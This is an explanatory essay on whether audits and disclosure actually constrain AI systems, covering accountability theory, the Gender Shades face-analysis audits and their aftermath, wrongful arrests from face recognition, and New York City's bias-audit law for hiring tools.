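# Whether audits and transparency constrain AI systems or only report on them

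## What audits and transparency are, and how a report can change a system

An AI audit examines an artificial intelligence system, or the company that made it, against stated expectations, with the aim of holding someone accountable for the result. Transparency is the wider practice of giving the public, a regulator or the people a system affects information about the system, its testing or its failures. Both are now standard proposals for governing AI. The European Union requires the largest online platforms to undergo an independent audit every year, and the developers of the most capable models publish "system cards", documents that describe a model's tests and known risks. Audits and disclosures both produce reports, and whether they constrain an AI system depends on what people do after reading those reports.

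### Audits and accountability

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) defines an audit as a comparison of a system's performance with its expected behaviour, and treats it as one part of a larger accountability process. The expectation can come from a law, a technical standard or the company's own promises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides auditing into verification, which checks whether a claim is true, such as a claim about how much computing power was used to train a model, and evaluation, which measures what a system or company is like.

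Accountability gives a finding its force. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a company's board. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. People also use "accountable" as praise, and in *Two Concepts of Accountability* Bovens separates that virtue from the mechanism. This section is about the mechanism.

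*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) uses Magna Carta to illustrate accountability. Clause 61 of the 1215 charter let four barons bring a grievance to the king and demand redress, and a body of twenty-five had the right to enforce the charter by arms. Without that right, the barons could have done little more than complain. Kun therefore holds that accountability requires sanctions. Kun also adds a last step that most definitions leave out, updating the AI itself, since punishment for past conduct is only a tool for getting better conduct later.

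### Who audits, and what the auditor can see

By convention, there are three types of audit. In a first-party audit, a company's staff examine its own product. In a second-party audit, a customer, or a firm it hires, examines a supplier's product, usually to check that it meets the contract. A city buying face-recognition software might ask for one. In a third-party audit, the examiner neither built the system nor uses it.

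Some writers, however, call an audit "second-party" when a company commissions it from a separate organisation to examine the company itself. It is simpler to call any outside auditor a third party, whoever pays, and to treat payment by the audited company as a separate reason for caution. Raji and colleagues also note that investigations by journalists, academics and campaigners are conventionally not called audits, although they have produced some of the best-known evidence of bias in AI systems. Who controls an investigation may be a better guide than its label. In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a Washington nonprofit, Bogen (2025) asks whether the developer decides which systems the auditor examines, which questions the auditor may ask and whether the findings are published.

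What an auditor can find also depends on access. Black-box access lets the auditor send inputs to a system and read its outputs, much as any user does. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) also describe "grey-box" access, which gives a partial view of the model's internals, and "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

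A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones will cause trouble and can easily miss a failure that only a rare input triggers. An auditor with white-box access can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards failure, search the internals for the mechanism behind a bad output, or train the model a little further to see whether it has a hidden dangerous ability. Casper and colleagues also warn that a developer who knows the black-box tests can adjust the model's answers on those tests without fixing the underlying flaw. Developers object that shared weights might leak. One answer is to let auditors run whatever procedures they like on the model remotely, without being able to copy it.

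*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an audit because it yields concrete evidence about a particular system, works regardless of the system's internal design, and makes queries easy to repeat. This defence assumes that a system behaves the same way under test as it does in use. According to Brundage and colleagues, as of December 2025 most outside evaluators of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at the time) had only black-box access, while a few government institutes had begun to try deeper access.

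### Six routes from a report to a change

Bogen sorts the goals of assessment into four: to inform (learn what a system is like and what risks it carries), to evaluate (judge whether the system and its safeguards are adequate), to communicate (make the findings intelligible to others), and to change how the people responsible behave. A report can meet the first three goals without changing the system. Bogen observes that nearly all of the goals depend on the assumption that findings will somehow lead institutions to reduce the risk, and that people have very different ideas of how. There are at least six routes by which a report can have this effect.

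An audit can change a system most directly when a regulator or large buyer refuses to allow the system's use until it has passed. The United States regulates medicines this way, and Brundage and colleagues trace the rule to 1937, when a preparation of the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. The regulator or buyer needs the power to refuse and has to do its own checking. If it leaves the checking to the manufacturer, unsafe products may get through, which is the lesson Brundage and colleagues draw from the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. This approach is harder to apply to AI because developers keep altering their systems after release, so an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks.

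Regulators can issue orders or fines once a system is in use, but they need legal power, staff and a standard to enforce, and may lack any of these. New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish bias audits of their hiring tools but, as *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024) points out, does not require them to stop using a biased one. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, auditors must grade a platform "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and any grade below "positive" must come with recommendations and a timetable. Bogen doubts that the audits will change much while the law leaves open what platforms should do about a given risk.

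Regular audits can be a poor measure of a company's conduct even when a regulator requires them. The US Federal Trade Commission often settles privacy cases by requiring the company to obtain regular outside assessments. Goodman and Trehu report in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* that Chris Hoofnagle examined these assessments and found little relation between success in them and good privacy practice. Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance for a period in which courts had ruled against it several times. Part of the problem was that the assessments measured the company against its own goals.

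A third way a report can change a system is through the courts. A judge can award compensation or end a practice, but only if someone sues. That person must know that an AI system played a part, have legal standing, and connect the harm to the system. An audit can supply evidence on these points, but it can also help the defendant. *Fairness Audits as Theater*, a 2026 essay on the blog of the machine-learning conference ICLR, warns that a company facing a lawsuit can present its audit as proof of due diligence. Brundage and colleagues describe much the same effect as a benefit, because a firm that relied on a credible audit can show that it took reasonable care. Both descriptions seem right, and which one applies depends on how good the audit was.

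Buyers and the public can act without any legal power. Customers can go elsewhere, insurers can refuse cover, and newspapers can embarrass companies. Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organisation, is an encouraging precedent because manufacturers will pay for certification if people avoid goods that lack it. But the buyer is often not the person at risk. Raji and colleagues note that companies that make policing software naturally put the police first, and the people who live under that policing may want something quite different. Embarrassment has limits too. Ananny and Crawford observe in *Seeing without knowing* that exposure moves only those who are vulnerable to it, and that data brokers, the firms that trade in personal information, have so far withstood calls for openness.

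A report can sometimes change a system without outside pressure, because it tells the developer something it wanted to know. Brundage and colleagues write that government institutes in Britain and the United States have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. (Several of these authors work for organisations that test AI models, so they have an interest in the practice spreading.) This can fail inside the company, where acting on a finding may delay a launch. Raji and colleagues cite reports that Facebook suppressed its own researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company has suppressed a finding or fixed the problem without announcing it.

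The last of the six is deterrence, which works before anyone examines the system. In a passage that Kun quotes, Bovens writes that many actors anticipate a forum's negative verdict and adjust their policies beforehand. Deterrence depends on the developer, which will act only if it expects both a competent examination and an unpleasant consequence. It can also misdirect a company, which may prepare for what it knows the auditor will measure and neglect the harm. Deterrence is the hardest of the six to study because a problem that never arose produces no finding.

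### When a change counts as a constraint

A change that follows a report may have had another cause. The developer may have already planned the fix, replaced the whole model for commercial reasons, or changed course to comply with an upcoming law. For judging audits, a constraint is a change in what a system does, or in whether anyone uses it, that would not have happened without the audit or disclosure. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the audit, so the evidence is always indirect. The evidence is stronger if the change came soon after the finding and addressed that finding in particular, and stronger still if similar systems that nobody audited stayed as they were. The pre-release fixes above came soon after the findings and addressed them specifically, but it is harder to say whether the developers' own staff would have caught the same problems before launch.

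Cases can be compared by answering the same four questions about each: what the audit or disclosure found, who had to act on it, what changed, and whether the same harm came back. Having to act means having a duty that someone has the power to enforce, which is more than an interest in the subject. The change can be any remedy, from a software fix to withdrawal or compensation. The last question is needed because a real remedy can still fail. Answering it takes some care, since a harm may return but less often, or may seem to have gone only because nobody is observing it any more.

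Meta's civil rights audit illustrates these questions, though it concerned the company's policies more than any algorithm. Facebook, as Meta was then called, commissioned the audit in 2018 under pressure from Congress and civil rights groups, and the auditors published an 89-page final report in July 2020. They found that the company's decision to leave up certain posts by President Trump was a significant setback for civil rights, and they criticised its handling of hate speech and election misinformation. Nobody outside the company could make it act on the findings. Sheryl Sandberg, then its chief operating officer, promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals but not all of them. In 2021, disclosures by the whistleblower Frances Haugen renewed criticism of the same shortcomings. The German Marshall Fund paper accepts that the auditors were independent and critical, but faults the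 audit for following no predetermined standards and having no mechanism or benchmark to enforce change. Laura Murphy, who led the audit, however, wrote in 2021 that Facebook's latest crisis had overshadowed important and tangible outcomes.

### The dispute over audit-washing

Doubts about auditing are older than AI. In *The Audit Society*, Power described how auditing in Britain and North America spread after the early 1980s from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. The book's subtitle, *Rituals of Verification*, conveys the suspicion that audits can satisfy a political demand for control without providing any. Ananny and Crawford argue that transparency has a similar problem, because people can see inside a system without understanding it, and understand it without being able to govern it. Disclosure can hide important facts among many unimportant ones, sometimes deliberately,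 and it leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and work out what to do. If abuses continue after they are exposed, the public may simply become cynical.

Goodman and Trehu use the term "audit-washing", by analogy with corporate greenwashing, for taking credit for an audit without doing the work that a serious one would demand. They argue that a bad audit is worse than useless, because it gives false assurance and a kind of permission to carry on. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that advertised perfect accuracy across all demographic groups, citing a test method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Meanwhile, legal actions in several jurisdictions were challenging how the company had obtained its pictures of faces, which the test did not measure. *Fairness Audits as Theater* adds that once a system is certified,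 regulators may conclude that they don't need to investigate further, and the people who complained may be too tired to start again.

One reply is that people can't correct problems they don't know about. Raji and colleagues, despite their doubts about company-controlled audits, credit outside investigations, including the Gender Shades study of face-analysis products, with voluntary moratoriums, successful lawsuits, and recalls or radical redesigns of deployed algorithms. Brundage and colleagues add that when no outsider checks safety claims, a careless developer can make the same claims as a careful one at lower cost, which puts the careful developer at a competitive disadvantage. The case against bad audits arguably depends on scrutiny too, since somebody showed that Google's privacy assessment was empty by comparing it with the court record.

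Goodman and Trehu want better audits, not fewer, and few people on either side would dispute Groves's view that audits are necessary for accountability but not sufficient. The two sides disagree about reports that nobody is obliged to act on. Sceptics think such a report can be worse than no report, because it relieves pressure that might otherwise have led to a rule or the system's withdrawal. Defenders see it as the first step in a correction that a court, a buyer or a later law can finish. Only what happens to particular systems after particular reports can settle this, and the two views differ most over whether the harm returns.

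## The Gender Shades audit of face-analysis products

Gender Shades is probably the best-known audit of commercial AI products, and people who believe publicity can change an AI system often cite it. The researchers who ran it had no power over the companies they tested, and no law required those companies to respond. A second test the following year measured what had changed.

### The 2017 test

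The audit concerned gender classification, in which software guesses from a photograph of a face whether the person is a man or a woman. Technology companies sell this as an online service that other firms build into their own products. Joy Buolamwini began the project in 2016 as a master's student at MIT, after her own difficulties with face-detection software, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. (The League is the campaign group she founded.)

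In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) first examined two collections of faces that developers used to test their products. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other, so a product could score well on either while often failing on darker faces. They then built a more balanced collection, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had a high proportion of women. A dermatologist classified each person's skin on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge skin cancer risk, and the researchers counted types IV to VI as darker.

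In April and May 2017, Gender Shades tested the portraits on services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a product of the Chinese company Megvii, with only black-box access. The services were right 87.9% to 93.7% of the time overall, but Microsoft's misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women, Face++ 34.5% and IBM's 34.7%. None misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

To check whether poorer photographs from the African parliaments explained the difference, the researchers looked separately at South Africa, whose portraits were of good quality and showed people of many skin types. The pattern was the same there, and all of Microsoft's errors were on darker-skinned women. Gebru, one of the auditors, worked for the research arm of Microsoft, whose product was being tested. However, the paper gives enough detail for anyone to rebuild the benchmark and check the scores.

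The auditors borrowed their disclosure method from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually warn the manufacturer before telling the public. On 19 December 2017 they sent the three companies a version of the paper that named none of them. The *New York Times* reported the results and named the companies on 9 February 2018, and Buolamwini and Gebru presented the results at a conference two weeks later. Naming several competitors at once put each under pressure, because a company that did nothing would look worse if its rivals improved.

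### The re-audit of August 2018

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on 21 August 2018. All three companies had released new versions by then. IBM's came 66 days after the private notice, Microsoft's after 189 days and Face++'s after 190. Error on darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, while error on lighter-skinned men, which was already low, fell by 0.3 points at most. Overall accuracy rose by 5.7 to 8.3 points, so the companies did not have to trade accuracy for fairness.

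Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that were not in the first audit, Amazon and a small firm called Kairos. Amazon's service misclassified 31.37% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.50%, while neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men. The table gives the gap between each company's highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | Gap in 2017 (points) | Gap in August 2018 (points) |
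|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.52 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.71 |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.37 |

IBM responded fastest but improved the least. Its new version still misclassified 16.97% of darker-skinned women, although IBM had announced an error rate of 3.46% after repeating the audit itself. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99%, whereas the auditors counted every answer. A customer who saw only IBM's figure would have thought the problem was nearly solved, which is a good argument for having outsiders check the fix as well as the original fault.

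### Whether the audit caused the improvement

The timing and pattern of the changes strongly suggest that the audit influenced what the companies fixed or how soon. Their products improved most on darker-skinned women, the group the audit had singled out, and both IBM and Microsoft mentioned Gender Shades when they announced their updates. The companies may have been planning new versions anyway, but routine updates would probably not have focused so heavily on this group.

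The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it first appears. Nobody had tested either company in 2017, so the re-audit cannot compare their progress with that of the audited companies. Their services may have been improving at the same rate from a worse start, or may not have changed at all. The audited and unaudited companies also do not form two distinct groups. IBM's gap after the audit was much closer to Kairos's than to Microsoft's. Kairos had also followed the study closely, and its founder responded to it in public. If Kairos had already started work on the problem, the comparison would make the audit's effect look smaller than it was.

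*Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) provided better evidence a year later. It tested Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai, a company that no earlier study had audited, on photographs of 80 celebrities. By October 2019 the gap between best- and worst-served groups in gender classification was 0.25 points at Microsoft and 0.50 at Amazon, but 19.10 at Clarifai. Amazon's gap had been 31.37 points in August 2018, and the company released a new version after the re-audit named it. Amazon's two figures are not strictly comparable because the earlier test used parliamentary portraits, but the change of photographs is unlikely to explain so large a fall. Clarifai, which had not been publicly named, still had a gap like those of the first three companies in 2017. This contrast, together with the timing of the improvements, makes a fairly strong case that public naming caused much of the progress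 in gender classification.

### Other tasks, and the costs of the fix

*Saving Face* also examined the same companies' performance on tasks that nobody had audited. The accuracy gap between groups in guessing a person's age to within eight years was 29.47 points for Microsoft and 29.10 for Amazon, and both services were least accurate on darker-skinned women. The paper suggests that outside audits may encourage companies to fix only the tasks that auditors have publicly tested.

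That reading is plausible, but the data do not prove it. No earlier figures exist for age, so these gaps may have narrowed too. Age is also harder to guess than gender. Clarifai's age gap was only 11.21 points, but this was not a success, because its service was wrong about almost half of all faces. Even so, neither Microsoft nor Amazon had been as successful with age as with gender, and a buyer would have been wrong to take the improved gender scores as evidence of a generally fair product.

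Several people who had worked on the original audit or its sequel helped write *Saving Face*, which is blunt about the limits of their method. The paper argues against using gender classification as the measure at all, because software that sorts everyone into men and women can harm transgender and non-binary people even when it is accurate by its own standard. It also opposes proposals in Congress and elsewhere to use good audit results to certify products as safe to use. An accuracy score, like the one Clearview AI advertised, doesn't show how a company collected its data or what its customers do with the product.

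To make its software work on a wider range of faces, IBM assembled a dataset called Diversity in Faces from photographs that people had posted on Flickr. The licences allowed public use, but neither the photographers nor the people photographed had agreed to the pictures being used for face recognition. *Saving Face* points out that the burden of such collection tends to fall on the groups missing from the earlier data.

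### Withdrawals from police sales, and wrongful arrests

Guessing someone's gender wrongly is insulting and sometimes inconvenient, but errors in face recognition, a different task in which software judges whether two pictures show the same person, can put people in jail. In a 2019 study of 189 algorithms, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. The highest rates were often for African American women. Those figures are seven years old, so they are a poor guide to the products that police buy today, and an average across many algorithms would hide large differences between them. In June 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) still reported, in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), that tests had repeatedly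 found higher false-match rates for people of colour, women, the young and the old. The ACLU was bringing the lawsuit, so it was not a neutral source.

In June 2020, more than two years after the audit, IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to police until Congress passed a law on the subject. The immediate cause was clearly the protests that followed the murder of George Floyd, but Gender Shades had given campaigners evidence. Amazon shareholders who wanted the company to stop selling to police had cited it, as had Kamala Harris, then a senator, in letters to federal agencies. Microsoft later announced that it would retire gender classification in 2023, along with software that guessed age and emotion. The Algorithmic Justice League counts this among the project's results. Withdrawing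 the function is a more complete remedy than the improved accuracy of 2018 because it prevents misclassification instead of reducing it.

Wrongful arrests continued after three large sellers withdrew. In April 2026, Yu and Wessler of the ACLU listed 14 people whom US police are publicly known to have wrongly arrested after a false match. The earliest arrest was in February 2019, a year after Gender Shades became public, and 11 of the 14 came after June 2020. The list includes one to three arrests for each year from 2019 to 2025. It identifies the police forces but not the software makers, so it is unclear from the list whether any product from the audit was involved.

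The list also can't show whether the technology is becoming more or less dangerous, because nobody knows how many searches the police run, and cases can take years to surface. Kimberlee Williams, the fourteenth person on the list, was arrested in Oklahoma in 2021 on warrants from Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank's investigator had emailed a picture of a suspect to a national network of police and private investigators, and a member ran a face-recognition search and sent back her name. The investigator told police in one county that the match came from face-recognition software, but told police in two others only that someone had "recognized" her. She spent six months in jail. Most of the known victims are Black, but Williams is white, and so is Robert Dillon, the plaintiff in the Florida lawsuit, as Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit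 from Florida man* notes.

Accuracy is only part of the problem in these wrongful arrests. A police search compares a suspect's picture with a large database and returns the most similar faces, so a wrong match tends to be an innocent lookalike. If detectives then put that person's photograph in a line-up with random faces, a witness is quite likely to choose it. Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven of the wrongful arrests to tainted line-ups. In other cases, police ignored plain signs of a mistake. Detroit officers arrested Porcha Woodruff when she was eight months pregnant, although the suspect in the picture was not, and New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller than the man they wanted. Software with equally low error rates for every group would still return lookalikes, and detectives could still fail to check alibis.

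The strongest constraints on police use of face recognition have come from courts and legislatures. Detroit's police department wrongly arrested Robert Williams in 2020. To settle his lawsuit, it agreed that officers would no longer seek an arrest warrant based only on a face-recognition lead and a line-up. Indiana has a similar law, and more than 20 cities and other jurisdictions have banned police use entirely. Regulators can also restrict private users, and the Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition. The ACLU's list has no Detroit arrest after February 2023, but there are so few cases that this may be chance.

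Elsewhere, police forces often have sensible policies that officers do not follow. Alain Vizcay Osorio was jailed in Kentucky in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque. According to his lawsuit, the Florence police department's policy allowed officers to use a face-recognition match only as a lead. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also declined, at this stage, to give the detective the immunity that often protects officials from being sued. If other courts agree, officers who ignore such policies will risk being sued personally.

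McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, reports that a woman who spent six months in jail is suing over a facial recognition match by police in North Dakota. Her complaint alleges that the police treated the match as sufficient grounds for an arrest. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, found that a police report on an innocent man in Jacksonville, Florida, still existed after a judge had ordered its removal.

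### How typical the case is

Most audits do not have even the limited success of Gender Shades. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 341 academic papers on auditing from computing conferences between 2018 and 2022, along with audits by journalists, campaigners, regulators, law firms and consultants. It found that results such as a redesigned product, a recall or a new regulation were "fairly uncommon". The search left out general science journals and most social science, and it included papers that only implicitly aimed to hold someone to account, so some of the researchers may never have pressed a company to act. But Deborah Raji, who led the re-audit, also co-wrote this survey, and she had more reason than most to think well of audits.

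Gender Shades had advantages that many audits lack. Anyone could buy access to the services, the fault could be expressed as a single embarrassing number, and the companies were competing for the same customers. They could also fix the fault, apparently by training on more varied faces, without making the product worse or giving up a line of business. An auditor who tells a company to stop doing something profitable should expect more resistance.

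Research on workplace safety gives a better measure of what publicity can do. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted a policy of issuing a press release whenever an inspection led to a large fine, usually at least $40,000. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used this threshold as a natural experiment. Employers did not know about the threshold, so a company fined slightly more than $40,000 was much like one fined slightly less, except that it was more likely to appear in the local newspaper. Johnson looked at what inspectors later found at other nearby workplaces in the same industry.

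In Johnson's 2017 draft, workplaces within five kilometres of a company just above OSHA's threshold for a press release had 0.45 fewer violations at later inspections than those near a company just below it. But OSHA applied the threshold loosely, so crossing it raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives the effect of a press release, about 1.7 fewer violations, a 73% fall from the comparison workplaces' average of 2.36. There were also fewer accidents serious enough to kill a worker or put at least three in hospital. Johnson found no effect at made-up thresholds, used as a check, or on workplaces in other industries.

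The published paper estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The draft's estimate was at least 40, but it excluded workplaces more than five kilometres away. Either number is remarkable, and the study's design is far stronger than anything available for Gender Shades because it compares companies that fell on either side of a cutoff by chance.

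Johnson found that publicity about one employer improved the behaviour of others that OSHA had not named. Gender Shades had not audited Amazon, Kairos or Clarifai, and their products did not show the same improvement. Amazon and Kairos still had large gaps six months after the *New York Times* article, and Clarifai had one in late 2019. OSHA could inspect a neighbouring factory next, and its press releases described breaches of the law. A software company had less reason to fear that two researchers would choose it next, and misclassifying women's faces broke no safety rule. But fear of inspectors does not seem to be the whole explanation, because violations of the kinds described in the press releases fell no more than other violations.

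Johnson thinks employers were mainly worried about how their workers would react. After a press release, compliance improved a great deal in places with strong unions, even at workplaces without a union, but it did not improve in places with weak unions. Johnson's 2022 slides add that the effect was larger where local newspapers were healthy. Publicity therefore seems to work best when the people at risk hear about the danger and can punish the company for ignoring it. The people face software misjudges rarely buy it or work for its maker, so they have much less of this power. Those the police wrongly arrest can sue, but two years after his arrest Osorio had only won the right to continue his lawsuit.

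## New York City's bias-audit law for hiring tools

Gender Shades depended on two researchers choosing to run an audit and three companies choosing to respond. In New York City, by contrast, *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, but the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces it, held two rounds of public comment before settling the details. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), the rules took effect on 5 July 2023.

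### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to give a candidate a score, classification or recommendation. A program that ranks CVs may count, but a spreadsheet or junk-mail filter does not. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and the city's rules define that phrase narrowly. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that gives equal weight to the software's score and an interviewer's opinion can therefore use the software without an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies.

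An employer that uses a tool covered by the law needs a new audit every year. The auditor must not have helped build, distribute or use the tool, and must have no financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The auditor can still charge for the work, and a vendor can arrange one audit for many of its customers. The audit compares results for men and women, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. It doesn't have to consider age or disability.

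Before using the tool, the employer must publish a summary on its website with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group and how each group fared. It must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use such a tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. A notice on the company's careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the rules don't require employers to provide one, so a candidate who distrusts the software may have to apply elsewhere.

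The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of using an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), the first large study of the law, puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year. That is a large sum for a small firm, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more.

Local Law 144 sets no passing mark. An auditor in New York only has to report the numbers, whereas the EU's platform audits have to end in a grade. In one worked example in the city's rules, an imaginary employer uses software to score applicants for "culture fit", and 75% of Hispanic men but only 25% of Asian women score above the median. The rules use this example to show how to do the audit properly. The employer could keep using the software under the law once it had published the figures and given notice, although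 it might be breaking other laws against discrimination.

### How the impact ratio works

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its members that the tool selected, then divides it by the highest selection rate of any group. If the tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 42%, and the impact ratio for women is 0.42 divided by 0.50, or 0.84.

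Under the four-fifths rule, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination, treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method may be putting a group at a disadvantage. The EEOC calls this "merely a rule of thumb". It is not the legal test for discrimination, and Local Law 144 does not require anyone to meet it. Still, most employers would find a ratio of 0.84 reassuring.

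The figure is less reassuring if some applicants never stated their sex. The auditor has to report the number of these applicants but leaves them out of the calculation. Suppose the employer in this example had 40 more applicants, all women whose sex was not recorded. The table shows how the ratio depends on how many of them were selected, with the men's selection rate staying at 50%.

| The 40 unrecorded women | Women advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
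|---|---|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | 42 of 100 | 42% | 0.84 |
| 8 advanced | 50 of 140 | 35.7% | 0.71 |
| None advanced | 42 of 140 | 30% | 0.60 |
| All advanced | 82 of 140 | 58.6% | 1.17 |

A published ratio of 0.84 could therefore come from a tool that strongly favoured men or from one that favoured women. The extreme cases are unlikely, but a reader cannot rule them out from the audit.

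One selection can substantially change the ratio for a small group. In another of the city's worked examples, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised it to 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids unreliable numbers, but it also means that audits often give no ratio for the smallest minorities.

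Many tools score applicants without selecting them, and for these the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Employers rarely interview everyone in the top half, so an audit could follow the rules exactly and miss a disparity in who gets interviews. If a tool puts 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women above the median, the ratio between the groups is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, women are interviewed at 0.33 times the rate of men.

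### Employers that publish nothing

Wright and colleagues tested the law from a job seeker's point of view. About five months after it took effect, 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires. They found audit reports from 18 employers, or 5%, and notices to applicants from 13, or 3%.

The study couldn't establish that any particular employer had broken the law, even though these rates look like widespread noncompliance. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such a tool, or might have decided that its tool doesn't influence decisions enough for the law to apply. It might also have sent its notices by email, put its audit somewhere the students didn't look, or ignored the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can confirm that an employer has complied but not that it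 hasn't.

Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. The four-fifths rule matters in federal discrimination cases, so a company that publishes a low ratio may be giving evidence to people who want to sue it. A company that publishes nothing risks only a small fine, from an agency that would first have to work out whether the law applied. This may help explain why the published results looked good. The students' search found 13 distinct audit reports with 386 impact ratios, 96% of them above 0.8. The tools may have been mostly fair by this measure, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not cover them.

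### What the published audits leave out

A later study, *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), collected every audit its researchers could find between July 2023 and early November 2024. It analysed 44 reports containing 116 audits, each of one tool used for one kind of job. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection, and some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with the new one at the same web address. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, had published an audit. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though much of that software may not be covered by the law.

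In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because one audit can contain a dozen or more ratios and is counted if any of them is low. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone.

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues repeated the calculation in the table above for real audits, assuming each time that all the unknown applicants belonged to one group and that none of them advanced. They found that 70% of the impact ratios could then be below 0.8, though they acknowledge that the assumption is unrealistic. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the others, the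 share fell to 28%, which is a better guide but still the pessimistic end of a range.

Readers may also learn little about an employer from the audit it publishes. The rules allow an auditor to pool data from several employers that use the same tool, partly because one employer may have too few applicants for reliable statistics. But one employer may interview the top tenth of scorers and another the top half, and pooling can hide a problem at either. Gerchick and colleagues found what appeared to be the same results in audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all for tools made by the vendor HireVue. This may have been legal, but someone applying to JetBlue could not tell how much of the audit concerned JetBlue's applicants.

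When there isn't enough real data, auditors may use "test data", and 16% of the reports did. The rules set few requirements for test data. In at least one audit, the scores of invented applicants came from a random-number generator, and in another, the test data produced identical selection rates for every group. Random scores don't systematically favour any group, so auditing them can't show how a tool treats real people.

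Some companies advertised the results. One vendor wrote that its audit ensured that no biases influenced its screening, although the public version apparently omitted the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. This is audit-washing in Goodman and Trehu's sense, and the law makes it easier by requiring a document that looks like a certificate. Two of the paper's six authors work for the ACLU, which campaigns against discrimination in hiring, but they published their data and code, so an employer that disputes the findings can check them.

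### The state's audit of the city

The studies could show that audits were rare and often poor, but only the city could impose penalties. In June 2025 the head of DCWP told the City Council that the agency had received few complaints about the law and would continue its "education-first approach". According to the *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025), the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination, and the administration that brought in the law had given it no new resources for the job.

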